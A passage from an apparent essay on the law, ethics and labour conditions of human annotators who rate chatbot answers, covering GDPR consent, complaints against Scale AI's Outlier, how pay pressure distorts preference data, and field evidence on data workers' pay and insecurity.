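In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German competition authority's order barring Facebook from requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data about their activity on other sites and apps. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important sign that users may not have consented freely, and that the company must prove they did. Users must be able to refuse each use of data that the service does not need without giving up the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that data use.

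Carnival's passengers could refuse the Florida clause only by not taking the cruise, and the American court accepted that. Under *Meta*, leaving the service altogether is not an adequate way to refuse. The European rule also lets a person accept a job or a service and still reject an unnecessary use of her data, even when standard terms bundle the two together. The ruling concerned a social network's users, but the same reasoning matters for annotators and for people whose chats a company uses for training by default.

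Companies can often avoid the question of whether consent was freely given, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. A company may also use data if it objectively needs them to perform a contract, or if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. Both grounds have practical advantages over consent, which people can withdraw at any time and must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. A vendor that relied on consent for fraud checks would have to stop checking anyone who withdrew. If it dismissed people for refusing, it would have trouble showing that the others had agreed freely.

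Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for contributors follows this approach. It cites contractual necessity for providing the service, and legitimate interests for verifying identity, improving products and promoting the platform to contributors. Toloka likewise cites the contract and its interests in billing and preventing fraud when it tracks contributors' time. But it asks them to consent to identity checks. They may refuse or stop the checks at any time, though Toloka warns that it may then close their accounts. If refusing can mean losing the work, it's hard to see that consent as freely given, though Toloka might be able to justify the checks on other grounds.

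### The complaints against Outlier

European regulators now have to apply these rules to AI training work. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that each complaint is on behalf of one worker. Two went to the Austrian authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities. A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator, but according to the complaints Scale has no such office.

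The complaints allege that outside companies' trackers run while people work, that contributors must repeatedly scan their faces to verify their identity, and that Scale did not answer workers' requests for their own data. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch worker's network records from May 2026 showed connections to services including LinkedIn and Google. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory recorded cursor movements and keyboard input. No regulator had ruled on these allegations when the coverage appeared.

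Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, that they require contributors' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A separate tool records screens on some projects, and Scale said contributors activate it themselves.

That reply is hard to reconcile with Scale's own documents. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice on screen monitoring. According to the notice, the tool captures the screen about once a minute, and Scale's legal basis for this under the GDPR is its legitimate interests, not consent. A contributor who refuses can stay on Outlier and do other work, but cannot start or continue paid sessions on projects that require monitoring.

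Both statements can be true if "consent" has two meanings. Contributors may agree to monitoring in the everyday sense, by accepting the terms and starting the tool, while Scale bases its legal right to the data on something other than that agreement. But then Scale cannot answer the complaints just by saying that people agreed. Regulators would have to decide whether the monitoring is necessary and whether Scale's interest in it outweighs the workers' privacy.

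Companies may not be able to rely on legitimate interests for some of these practices. The EU's separate ePrivacy rules generally require consent before a company places a tracker that the service does not strictly need. For biometric data used to identify a person, the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. If Scale's face scans fall under Article 9 and no other exception applies, Scale needs explicit and free consent from people who may lose work by refusing.

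### Ruth's three arrangements in law

Lawyers would start with where Ruth lives and whether she is an employee, but her story specifies neither. If she is a contractor in variant 1, where she rates freely for $3 an hour and keeps her earnings if she leaves, her agreement almost certainly binds her. The vendor has done nothing wrongful that would amount to duress, and courts seldom rewrite a price. If she is an employee somewhere with a higher minimum wage, the vendor owes her the difference, but this would not undo her agreement to let it use her ratings.

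Ruth has a strong case for duress in variant 3, where the vendor threatens to keep $120 of her earned pay if she quits. The threat resembles the one in *Rich & Whillock*, and wage law would usually forbid it if she is an employee. But duress only makes a contract voidable, so hers stands unless she acts to cancel it.

American contract law also has a rule for pressure from a third party. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, a person can cancel a contract that an outsider pressured her into, unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the pressure, and has paid or otherwise relied on the deal. The rule doesn't fit Ruth's case exactly, because the developer has a contract with the vendor and may have none with her. Applied by analogy, it would protect a developer that knew nothing of the pressure, as Enoch's account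 does, but not one that had reason to be suspicious and asked no questions.

In variant 2, Ruth loses access to the work if she disagrees with too many reference answers. Suppose she thinks a chatbot's reply is wrong but approves it because she expects approval to match the reference answer. Under terms like Toloka's, the vendor owns that rating as soon as she submits it. If the rating is linked to her account, it is probably also her personal data under the GDPR. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on an exam as information about the examiner as well as the candidate. The vendor would then need a legal ground to process the rating, but it could use the same ground as for her honest ratings. A developer could therefore have every permission the law requires and still train its model to give an answer that Ruth believes is wrong.

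## The view that ratings are evidence and only distortion matters

Conversely, a vendor can treat Ruth badly and still deliver ratings that match what she thinks. A developer that wants to learn people's preferences might therefore ask only whether anything changed the annotators' answers, not how the vendor treated them. On this view, unfair pay wrongs Ruth, but her ratings are still valid evidence if the pay didn't change them.

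A stolen thermometer measures a fever as well as an honestly bought one, because its reading depends on the patient's temperature and not on who owns it. Similarly, a rating is evidence of an annotator's preference if a different preference would have led her to give a different rating. Ruth's ratings in variant 1 pass this test, because she earns $3 an hour whichever answer she picks.

Courts rely on the same distinction when they compel witnesses. A court can force a witness to appear without dictating what she says, and it does not dismiss her testimony just because she did not want to come. It would have reason to distrust that testimony if someone had threatened to punish her unless she blamed the defendant.

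The view builds on Coyne's evidence role, in which a rating counts because of what the annotator says, not who she is. It also has the practical advantage that a developer can test for distortion without settling which baseline separates a threat from an offer, a question philosophers still dispute. To find out whether pay changes ratings, the developer can pay some annotators more than others and compare the groups' choices.

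### Care and pressure in the standard formula

The formula behind most reward models has no place for an annotator's circumstances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among its assumptions and notes that real data often violate them. Two extra terms are enough to show which circumstances matter:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta(u_A-u_B)+p\big)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are how good Ruth thinks each answer is, $\beta$ is how carefully she compares them, and $p$ is any pressure on her to choose A. As before, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The values below are illustrative. Suppose Ruth slightly prefers B, so $u_A-u_B=-0.5$.

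| Ruth's situation | $\beta$ | $p$ | Chance that she chooses A | Score gap (A minus B) that a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no pressure | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| Half as careful, no pressure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| Careful, pressure toward A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 | +1.0 |
| Half as careful, pressure toward A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 | +1.25 |

Carelessness makes Ruth's preference look weaker, but she still chooses B more often than A. Pressure can reverse this, as in the third row, where the reward model scores A one point higher than B although Ruth thinks A is half a point worse. When she is careless, less pressure is needed to reverse her choices. At full care, she chooses A more often when $p$ is above 0.5, and at half care the threshold is 0.25.

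In variant 1, $p$ is zero however low her wage is. It is also zero in variant 3, where the vendor keeps her earned pay if she quits. Either arrangement might lower $\beta$ by making her resentful or tired, but neither gives her a reason to favor A.

In variant 2, Ruth loses the work if she disagrees with too many reference answers, so $p$ rises above zero whenever she suspects that the reference answer is A. Her alternatives now matter because they determine how much she would lose. Suppose that each dollar an hour at stake adds 1 to $p$. With other work at $1.50, she stands to lose $1.50 an hour, which gives the 0.73 in the table. If the other work paid only 50 cents, the chance would rise to 0.88. If it paid $2.90, the chance would be 0.40, close to her free choice. Scarce alternatives therefore strengthen the pressure to match the reference answer, but only when pay depends on the answer.

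### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but does not change $p$. If annotators like Ruth compare A and B 100 times under the pressure in the third row, the share choosing A will typically be within about 4 percentage points of 73 percent. With 10,000 comparisons, it will typically be within half a point, which makes the developer more certain of the wrong figure.

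Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain why training cannot correct this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that fitting the standard formula brings the model's choice probabilities as close as possible to those in the data, and matches them exactly if the formula can represent them. This holds regardless of how the data came about, so a reward model recovers the 0.73 that annotators produced under pressure, not the 0.38 they would have produced freely.

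The usual checks may miss the problem too. If annotators feel equally pressured to favor every polite answer, their ratings look just like those of people who love politeness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held out from training. But a model that has learned the effects of this pressure will still pass if those comparisons came from the same annotators under the same rules.

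Some pressure is easier to remove. If a badly designed screen nudges people toward whichever answer appears first, the developer can shuffle the order so that each answer comes first equally often. In the example, A's share would then be about 43 percent, which at least puts B ahead. Shuffling does not help with reference answers, because that pressure depends on an answer's content rather than its position.

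A developer could estimate $p$ by having some annotators rate the same pairs without penalties, and then subtract it. This fails in practice when the pressure is very strong, because Ruth's choices then carry almost no information about her preference. At $p=5$, she chooses A 98.9 percent of the time if she slightly prefers B and 99.6 percent if she slightly prefers A.

### Who does the rating

Ratings can also mislead when every annotator is careful and free to choose. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, one of which favors A 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The population rate is 55 percent. If the first group supplies only a tenth of the annotators, the rate in the data is

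$$0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.3=0.35$$

A now appears to be the less popular answer, though nobody has misreported anything.

Unfair pay may affect the data by changing who provides the ratings. A wage of $3 an hour attracts people whose other work pays less, and they may want different things from a chatbot than other people do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists selection "by the platform's contracting process" among the ways that collecting feedback shapes the result. Someone who holds that only distortion matters should therefore count a skewed pool of raters as a distortion, which makes pay relevant even when it doesn't pressure anyone to answer differently.

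If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, it can give the first group's ratings more weight and recover the 55 percent. But this assumes that members who take the job think like those who don't. If the first group's annotators favor A only 60 percent of the time, the reweighted figure is 45 percent, still below half.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question is about the right dose of a medicine, expertise matters more than a representative pool. If the developer wants to learn a population's preferences, Coyne recommends using a representative pool and recording what share of people chose each answer, not just the most popular one. Coyne also advises against judging these annotators by reference answers or by how often they agree with one another, since members of a population can be expected to disagree.

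### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the values of A and B are 1 and 1.5. Subtracting 10 from both gives −9 and −8.5, but the difference is still −0.5, so every probability in the formula stays the same. As Pukdee and colleagues note, comparisons determine the values only up to an added constant. A choice of A over B can therefore show that A is better than B, but not that A is acceptable.

The thermometer analogy fails here because a thermometer has a fixed scale, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". This limit would remain even if the annotators were well paid and their ratings perfectly honest.

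*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) fixes the scale by letting annotators reject every answer on offer. It sets the score for rejection to zero, so an answer counts as acceptable if its score is positive. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. Under the paper's formula, annotators choose A 57 percent of the time, B 35 percent and rejection 8 percent. If the scores are −2 and −2.5, those figures become 11, 7 and 82 percent. Without the option to reject, annotators would choose A over B 62 percent of the time in both cases, so the developer could not tell the two cases apart.

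Developers can lose this information even after collecting it. Rho and Lee describe an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, in which annotators could mark both responses as invalid. Its creators used the label only to discard those examples. In Rho and Lee's own experiments, a system that learned from rejections returned 70 percent fewer unacceptable answers than one that always chose the best-scoring answer. A reject button would help less in variant 2 if Ruth feared that the vendor would count rejections against her.

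The limit also applies to Ruth's choice of job. Her taking $3 an hour over $1.50 shows which she prefers but not that $3 is acceptable, much as we would expect from contrastive consent.

### Options that people never had

When a rater chooses between two answers on a screen, the developer knows what the options were, but in other settings it often has to guess. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a learner guesses wrong. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging.

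The robot reasons with a formula much like the one for paired comparison. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the value of option $c$, then the probability of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet of peanuts at 2 and the plain one at 0, or the reverse. With $\beta=1$ and both packets in $C$, someone who likes flashy packaging buys the flashy packet 88 percent of the time, and someone who doesn't buys it 12 percent of the time. After seeing her buy the flashy packet once, the robot is 88 percent sure that she likes flashy packaging. But if she could see only the flashy packet, she would have bought it either way, and the robot should have stayed at 50 percent.

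Freedman and colleagues tested larger mistakes in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and learn how bad it was to cross lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot inferred her values from it. The researchers then measured regret, or how much worse the robot did by her true values than if it had known her real options.

Average regret was about zero when the best route was available to her and the robot's only mistake was to assume she had extra ones. It rose to 0.23 when the best route was among those the robot wrongly assumed she had, and to 2.06 when the robot also left out routes she did have. In the worst cases, she took a long route through lava because her only alternative was slightly worse. The robot assumed that all her alternatives were shorter and safer, so it inferred that she liked long routes and lava, when in fact she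 disliked both.

The typical damage was smaller than these averages suggest. Median regret was zero in every class of mistake, and a few extreme cases raised the last average. The experiments used artificial demonstrations rather than human ratings, so the figures show how the error works but don't measure how common it is in AI training.

A developer makes the same error about annotators by treating Ruth's staying in variant 3 as a sign that she likes the work. She would have had to give up her $120 to leave, but the developer assumes she could have kept it. Her ratings of individual answers could still be accurate. In variant 2, both answers are on the screen, but if Ruth would lose her job for choosing B, a learner that treats B as freely available makes the shopper mistake.

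### Paying annotators for honest effort

If ratings are evidence, developers need to know how to get good evidence from people whose effort they cannot see. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (an AI company) decides how to pay, and the agent (an annotator) decides how hard to work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose paying annotators a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test made of questions hidden among their ordinary tasks. One version of their model has an effort term that works like $\beta$, but no term that works like $p$. They argue that the test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the other tasks, and they use an existing reward model to find suitable comparisons.

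They tried this with 90 annotators on the platform Prolific. Some test questions were hidden ones made with their method, and others openly told people which answer to select. Annotators who got every test question right also did better on the remaining tasks, and the gap between them and the others was larger for the hidden questions.

Choosing test questions with nearly certain answers keeps pressure low on those questions, since most people would give the expected answer anyway. But annotators do not know which questions are tests, so when two responses are close in quality, someone who needs the bonus may still choose the one she thinks the company expects. And because an existing model selects the test questions, a person whose tastes that model has learned poorly could fail while answering honestly.

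A different method does not need a correct answer at all. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues first calculate how many ratings an expert would have to inspect to tell a committed annotator from a less committed one. For three of the four datasets they examined, it took roughly 100 to 500, because many comparisons were close and honest people could disagree. They suggest showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether they give the same answer both times. If $\eta$ is the share of tasks that an annotator does carefully and $\delta$ measures how often careful people change their minds, the chance of a match is

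$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, an annotator who is careful 95 percent of the time gives the same answer again on about 93 percent of repeated tasks, and one who is careful half the time does so on about 73 percent.

This check rewards Ruth for consistency without favoring A or B, so it adds nothing to $p$. But it cannot detect pressure from elsewhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that annotators who make no effort answer at random, so someone who always gives the answer she thinks her manager wants would pass easily.

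#### When an AI suggests the answer

Annotators increasingly check an AI's suggested answer instead of answering from scratch. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying these annotators for accuracy works less well as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, an annotator who accepts every suggestion is already 99 percent accurate. Careful checking adds at most one percentage point, so the payment per correct answer has to be very large to make the extra work worthwhile.

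In a simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, effort $e$ runs from 0 to 1, costs the annotator $e^2/2$, and gives her a chance $e$ of catching an error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the AI's error rate and $R$ the payment for each correct answer. She works harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, which happens at $e=R\varepsilon$. To get an effort of 0.8, the company has to offer 8 units of payment if the AI errs 10 percent of the time and 80 if it errs 1 percent of the time. They prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy entirely prevents the required payment from growing as errors become rarer.

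Their remedy is to plant tasks in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for correcting it. If the company plants errors in a share $\rho$ of tasks and pays a bonus $b$ for each correction, effort becomes $e=\rho b$, regardless of the AI's real error rate. Planting errors in 10 percent of tasks with a bonus of 8 units gives the same effort of 0.8, and the expected bonus is only 0.64 units per task.

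The design depends on the company knowing the right answer to each planted task. For arithmetic or medical facts, a bonus for matching that answer pushes annotators toward the truth. Questions of taste may have no right answer, so the same bonus would push annotators toward the company's opinion and could make their ratings worse evidence of their own tastes.

#### Paying people for agreeing with their peers

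When nobody can check the answers, peer prediction scores annotators by how their answers relate statistically to those of others. It aims to give honest annotators the highest average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that a higher average may not be enough to make people answer honestly. Suppose honest answers score 0 or 10 with equal probability, while a dishonest strategy always scores 4. Honesty has the higher average, 5 against 4, but an annotator who is fired for any score below 3 would lose her job half the time if she answered honestly and would always keep it if she used the dishonest strategy.

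This problem is likely to be worse for someone with no other income, because falling below the cutoff would hurt her more than a high score would help. Zhang and colleagues want a scoring method under which honest answers give at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. They found that no existing method naturally does this without strong assumptions, so they propose a new one and prove that it works for questions with two possible signals. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan also treat truthfulness separately from effort, but their abstract says they "hope to prove" their method's main guarantees.

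#### What these models assume about other work

Both models by Liu and colleagues include a fixed number, $U_0$, for how well off an annotator would be if she turned the contract down and, for instance, worked elsewhere. The company has to offer at least that much. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that in the ideal case, where the company can observe effort directly, its best payment exactly covers the annotator's effort and $U_0$.

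Worse alternatives therefore mean lower pay. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, suppose Ruth needs an extra $1 an hour to work carefully. If her other job pays $1.50, the company offers $2.50. If it pays 50 cents, the company offers $1.50 and gets ratings of the same quality. The model takes $U_0$ as given, so it treats an annotator who lives where jobs are scarce the same as one whose vendor has made leaving expensive by holding $120 of her pay.

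Yin and colleagues do not include the other work available to annotators in their model. In their statement on the paper's wider impact, they ask companies to ensure fair wages and respect annotators' autonomy, but their payment rule requires neither. These papers can help a company collect more accurate ratings, but they do not show that the company has treated its annotators fairly.

### Accurate data that someone obtained wrongly

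A person who cares only about distortion has no objection to variant 3 if Ruth's ratings are sincere, even though the vendor is threatening to withhold pay she has earned.

Criminal courts have faced a similar problem with confessions. In *Rogers v. Richmond, Warden* (1961), a man convicted of murder said the authorities had coerced his two confessions. Connecticut's courts had considered whether the confessions were reliable in deciding whether he gave them voluntarily. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Courts exclude coerced confessions because of how the authorities obtained them, it wrote, "not because such confessions are unlikely to be true."

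Scientific journals have applied a similar rule to data. The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021) reports that *Human Genetics* withdrew a study of nearly 38,000 men in China, including Tibetans and Uyghurs who almost certainly had not given proper consent. According to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, another genetics journal retracted 18 articles because the consent documents did not match the research. A person's DNA sequence, unlike a rating, can't change depending on whether she agreed to provide it, but the journals still withdrew the papers.

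A defender can accept all of this by limiting the claim to whether a rating is valid evidence and treating permission as a separate question. This is more plausible than saying that only distortion matters, but it gives up the idea that a developer can ignore how its vendor treats people as long as the data are good.

The comparison with confessions also has a limit. Excluding a confession protects the person who made it, because prosecutors can no longer use it against him. If a developer deletes Ruth's ratings, that doesn't protect her, because the vendor still has her $120.

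## How few alternatives data workers have

The $1.50 an hour that Ruth could earn elsewhere is an invented figure. Real annotators' alternatives are hard to measure. Most studies cover data workers in general, including people who label images, transcribe speech or moderate social media posts, and few report separately on people who compare chatbot answers. Most rely on workers who volunteer to take part, and hardly any compare the work with other jobs the same people could get.

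### Pay compared with other work

A randomized trial in Nairobi is an exception, because it followed similar people who did not get the work. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) studied 1,115 young people who applied for a free ten-day course at Sama, a vendor whose clients have included Google and Meta. It randomly assigned 548 applicants to the course plus a job referral to Sama, 286 to the course alone, and 281 to a control group that got neither. The project ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*.

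About two and a half years after they applied, people in the referral group earned 37 percent more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60 percent for women and 26 percent for men. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so if the referral had little effect on the rest, the gain for those who worked there was roughly twice the group average.

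More of this gain came from longer hours than from higher hourly pay. The referral group worked 22 percent more hours, so its earnings per hour were only about 12 percent higher ($1.37/1.22\approx1.12$). Sixty percent of the young people had no job when they applied, so for many of them the realistic alternative to Sama was unemployment.

Other digital work also seems to have been scarce. After 16 months, people who got only the course earned less than the control group. Atkin and colleagues think these people were holding out for digital jobs they could not find. Sama partnered with the researchers, but random assignment makes it hard for a partner to bias the result.

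The control group matters because companies tend to compare what workers earn now with what they earned before. Vota (2026) recalls in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that Sama, then called Samasource, claimed its workers' incomes quadrupled after four years. Some of those workers would have found jobs in that time without Sama, and a before-and-after comparison wrongly counts those gains as the company's effect.

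Later evidence on Sama is less favorable but also weaker. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies out of 10 on working conditions. It gave Sama 3, down from 5 two years earlier. Sama refused the researchers access to its offices and did not approve a company-wide survey, so they interviewed 32 workers from Kenya and Uganda whom they found through unions, worker organizations, other contacts and a public call on social media. People with complaints are probably more likely to answer such a call.

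Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid on time and above the legal minimum. In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to about $238 a month. At 22 nine-hour shifts a month, the usual pattern at the time of the trial, this comes to $1.20 per hour on shift. The researchers judged the salary too low to support a family, because Sama's estimate of a living wage left out the cost of feeding dependents. Several interviewees said they lived hand to mouth or borrowed money. These findings don't contradict the trial, because a wage can be too low to live on and still be better than anything else available.

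Earnings on online platforms, which usually pay by the task, are harder to compare because they change from day to day. Fairwork (2025) rated 16 such platforms and described Alejandra, a Peruvian with a social science degree who worked through the vendor Appen. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day for six to nine hours of work. Over 22 days that would be $220 to $330, close to what the researchers describe as a basic monthly salary in Peru. But on some days she earned only $1 or $3. She had sought online work partly to avoid a nine-to-five office job.

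The main American evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, the union that represents workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025, recruiting through social media and worker networks. Both groups campaign for better conditions. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the results that September. Some of the figures are inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which appears as both 19 and 23 percent.

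The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. A worker with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity do not report what other jobs the respondents could get, but minimum wages give a rough idea. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state minimum was $13.75. If he could find another legal job with the same hours, he would lose at most 25 cents an hour by switching, whereas Ruth would lose half her pay.

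GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) covers data work across Asia and Africa but includes no worker survey. The Aapti Institute wrote it for GIZ, Germany's development agency, drawing on interviews with 38 experts and three regional consultations. It describes a young workforce with many university graduates who could not find suitable jobs at home, and cites pay of $1.50 to $2 an hour in some places. It also cites press reports that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT while Kenyans earned less than $2 for similar tasks. This gap shows why companies send the work to Kenya, but not what Kenyan annotators could earn in another local job.

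These accounts agree on many points, but they are not fully independent. One of the experts GIZ consulted works at TechEquity, and the German ministry that commissioned the study also helps fund Fairwork.

### What people lose by leaving

Someone who leaves a data job may have to repeat unpaid tests and training to get another. In the American survey, 53 percent of respondents said they were not paid for qualifying tests, and 26 percent said they were not paid for training. One person who had used several platforms described passing unpaid tests and then getting no tasks. Confidentiality agreements can also make it harder to find another job. A rater for Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, said these agreements hurt résumés because workers cannot describe what they did.

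At Sama, the larger worry was that the company would not renew a contract. As of October 2025, it offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years, and paid no severance when a fixed-term contract ended. Workers then went "on the bench", which meant waiting without wages or benefits in case Sama rehired them. Interviewees told Fairwork that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. By that October, Sama had tied contract lengths to client projects, which gave some people more security than before.

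GIZ describes similar insecurity elsewhere, including contracts shorter than six months. In Kenya, some employers timed contracts to expire just before workers qualified for regular benefits.

None of this is quite like variant 3, in which Ruth quits and the vendor keeps $120 she has already earned. The nearest real case is secondhand. An American worker said that a platform suspended another American worker's account when it held almost $1,000 of his earnings, and that he got the account back two years later. He lost access to his money because he was suspended, not because he quit.

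Payment problems are common. For its platform ratings, Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. About 31 percent had at some point not been paid for work, and 38 percent had been paid late. The sample was not meant to be representative, and it included translators and other freelancers as well as annotators. The figures combine many causes, such as clients rejecting work, so they don't show how often platforms withhold money that workers have clearly earned.

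People can also lose work by refusing one part of a job. Seventy percent of the American respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for disturbing content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. A Telus worker who was allowed to opt out said that afterward "I might not be working at all", because there might be no other tasks.

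### Dependence on one platform or client

In Fairwork's survey, 58 percent of workers said online platforms were their main source of income. These workers depend on platform work, but may not depend on any single platform. Abdi, a Kenyan student whom the researchers interviewed, began on Remotasks, which Scale AI owns, and now earns most of his income from Fiverr, Upwork and other platforms. If one of them closed his account, he would still have some work.

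Among the American respondents, 55 percent had at least one other job. They may have had good alternatives, or no single job may have paid enough. Insufficient pay was probably the reason for many of them, since 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance.

A worker who changes vendors may still depend on the same client. For example, a rater can leave GlobalLogic for Telus and still be rating for Google. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organization SOMO, uses public sources to map the vendors behind Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together, the five companies use at least 30 vendors. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These three numbers add up to 48, so many vendors must serve more than one of the companies.

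Vendors depend on a few large clients. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the technology companies spread their work over several vendors. Google had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and when it ended its contract in 2024, Appen cut at least 100 employees. Nobody outside Appen knows how many of its independent annotators lost work. A year earlier, American raters on the Google project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract for efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't show that the raise was a reason.

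Something similar happened at Scale AI in 2025. After Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of the company, Google said it would stop working with Scale. Google had reportedly supplied about a fifth of Scale's revenue. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to annotators' earnings or opportunities.

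Sama's workers felt the loss of a client even more directly. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the contract before it issued the redundancy notices. Sama had employed a little over 3,000 people in Kenya the year before, so about a third of them lost their jobs when one contract ended. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama is closing down, so the rest may lose their jobs too.

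This dependence matters in deciding when a developer shares responsibility for a vendor's pressure on workers. A worker at Digitive recalled that, before the vendor had secured the contract, a manager in charge of Google rating projects told a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job." If the account is right, the manager passed on pressure from competing for a client. The account does not show what Google had asked for or whether Google knew about the threat.

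### Contesting a rejected task or a lost account

Workers who cannot easily leave have more need of a way to object. Fairwork awarded a point for fair disciplinary and appeal procedures to 8 of the 16 platforms it assessed, most of them translation or general freelance platforms. None of the six best known for data work or paid research studies (Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen, Clickworker, Microworkers, Prolific and Remotasks) got the point. Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks evidence, so some of the six may have procedures that it could not confirm. But 40 percent of the workers it surveyed did not know of any appeal process, and a process gives little protection to workers who don't know about it.

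Alejandra's case shows how little a worker may learn about why she lost access to work. In September 2024, the day after she earned the $30 daily maximum, she found her account on a client's platform deactivated. An automated email from Appen listed possible reasons, such as working from another country, hiding her location or doing poor work. She says she had done none of these, and her quality scores were between 90 and 95 percent. Four months later, she still had no explanation. Fairwork gives only her version of events. Since the account was on a client's platform, Appen may not have made the decision or known the reason for it.

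In the United States, 31 percent of the respondents had experienced a suspension, and 88 percent of those received no pay while suspended. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, got only automated replies for three months until a manager intervened. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said platforms claim they give few details about suspensions in order to stop scammers. Someone who knows exactly what triggers a suspension can indeed avoid it and keep cheating, but that doesn't explain why honest workers cannot get a person to review the decision.

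Workers often do not know the standards they have to meet either. Only 14 percent of the American respondents found the measures for staying in good standing completely clear. Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. Managers discouraged appeals and told people to raise their average by doing more tasks well.

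Sama had formal complaint procedures, but workers feared that if they used them, their contracts would not be renewed. They could bring a colleague to termination meetings, but not a union representative or anyone else from outside. One worker told Fairwork that when people asked for higher pay or shorter hours, managers replied, "You have a choice; you can quit." Many applicants to Sama in Nairobi had been unemployed, so quitting was not much of an option. Sama promised to keep complaints out of renewal decisions, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether it had done so.

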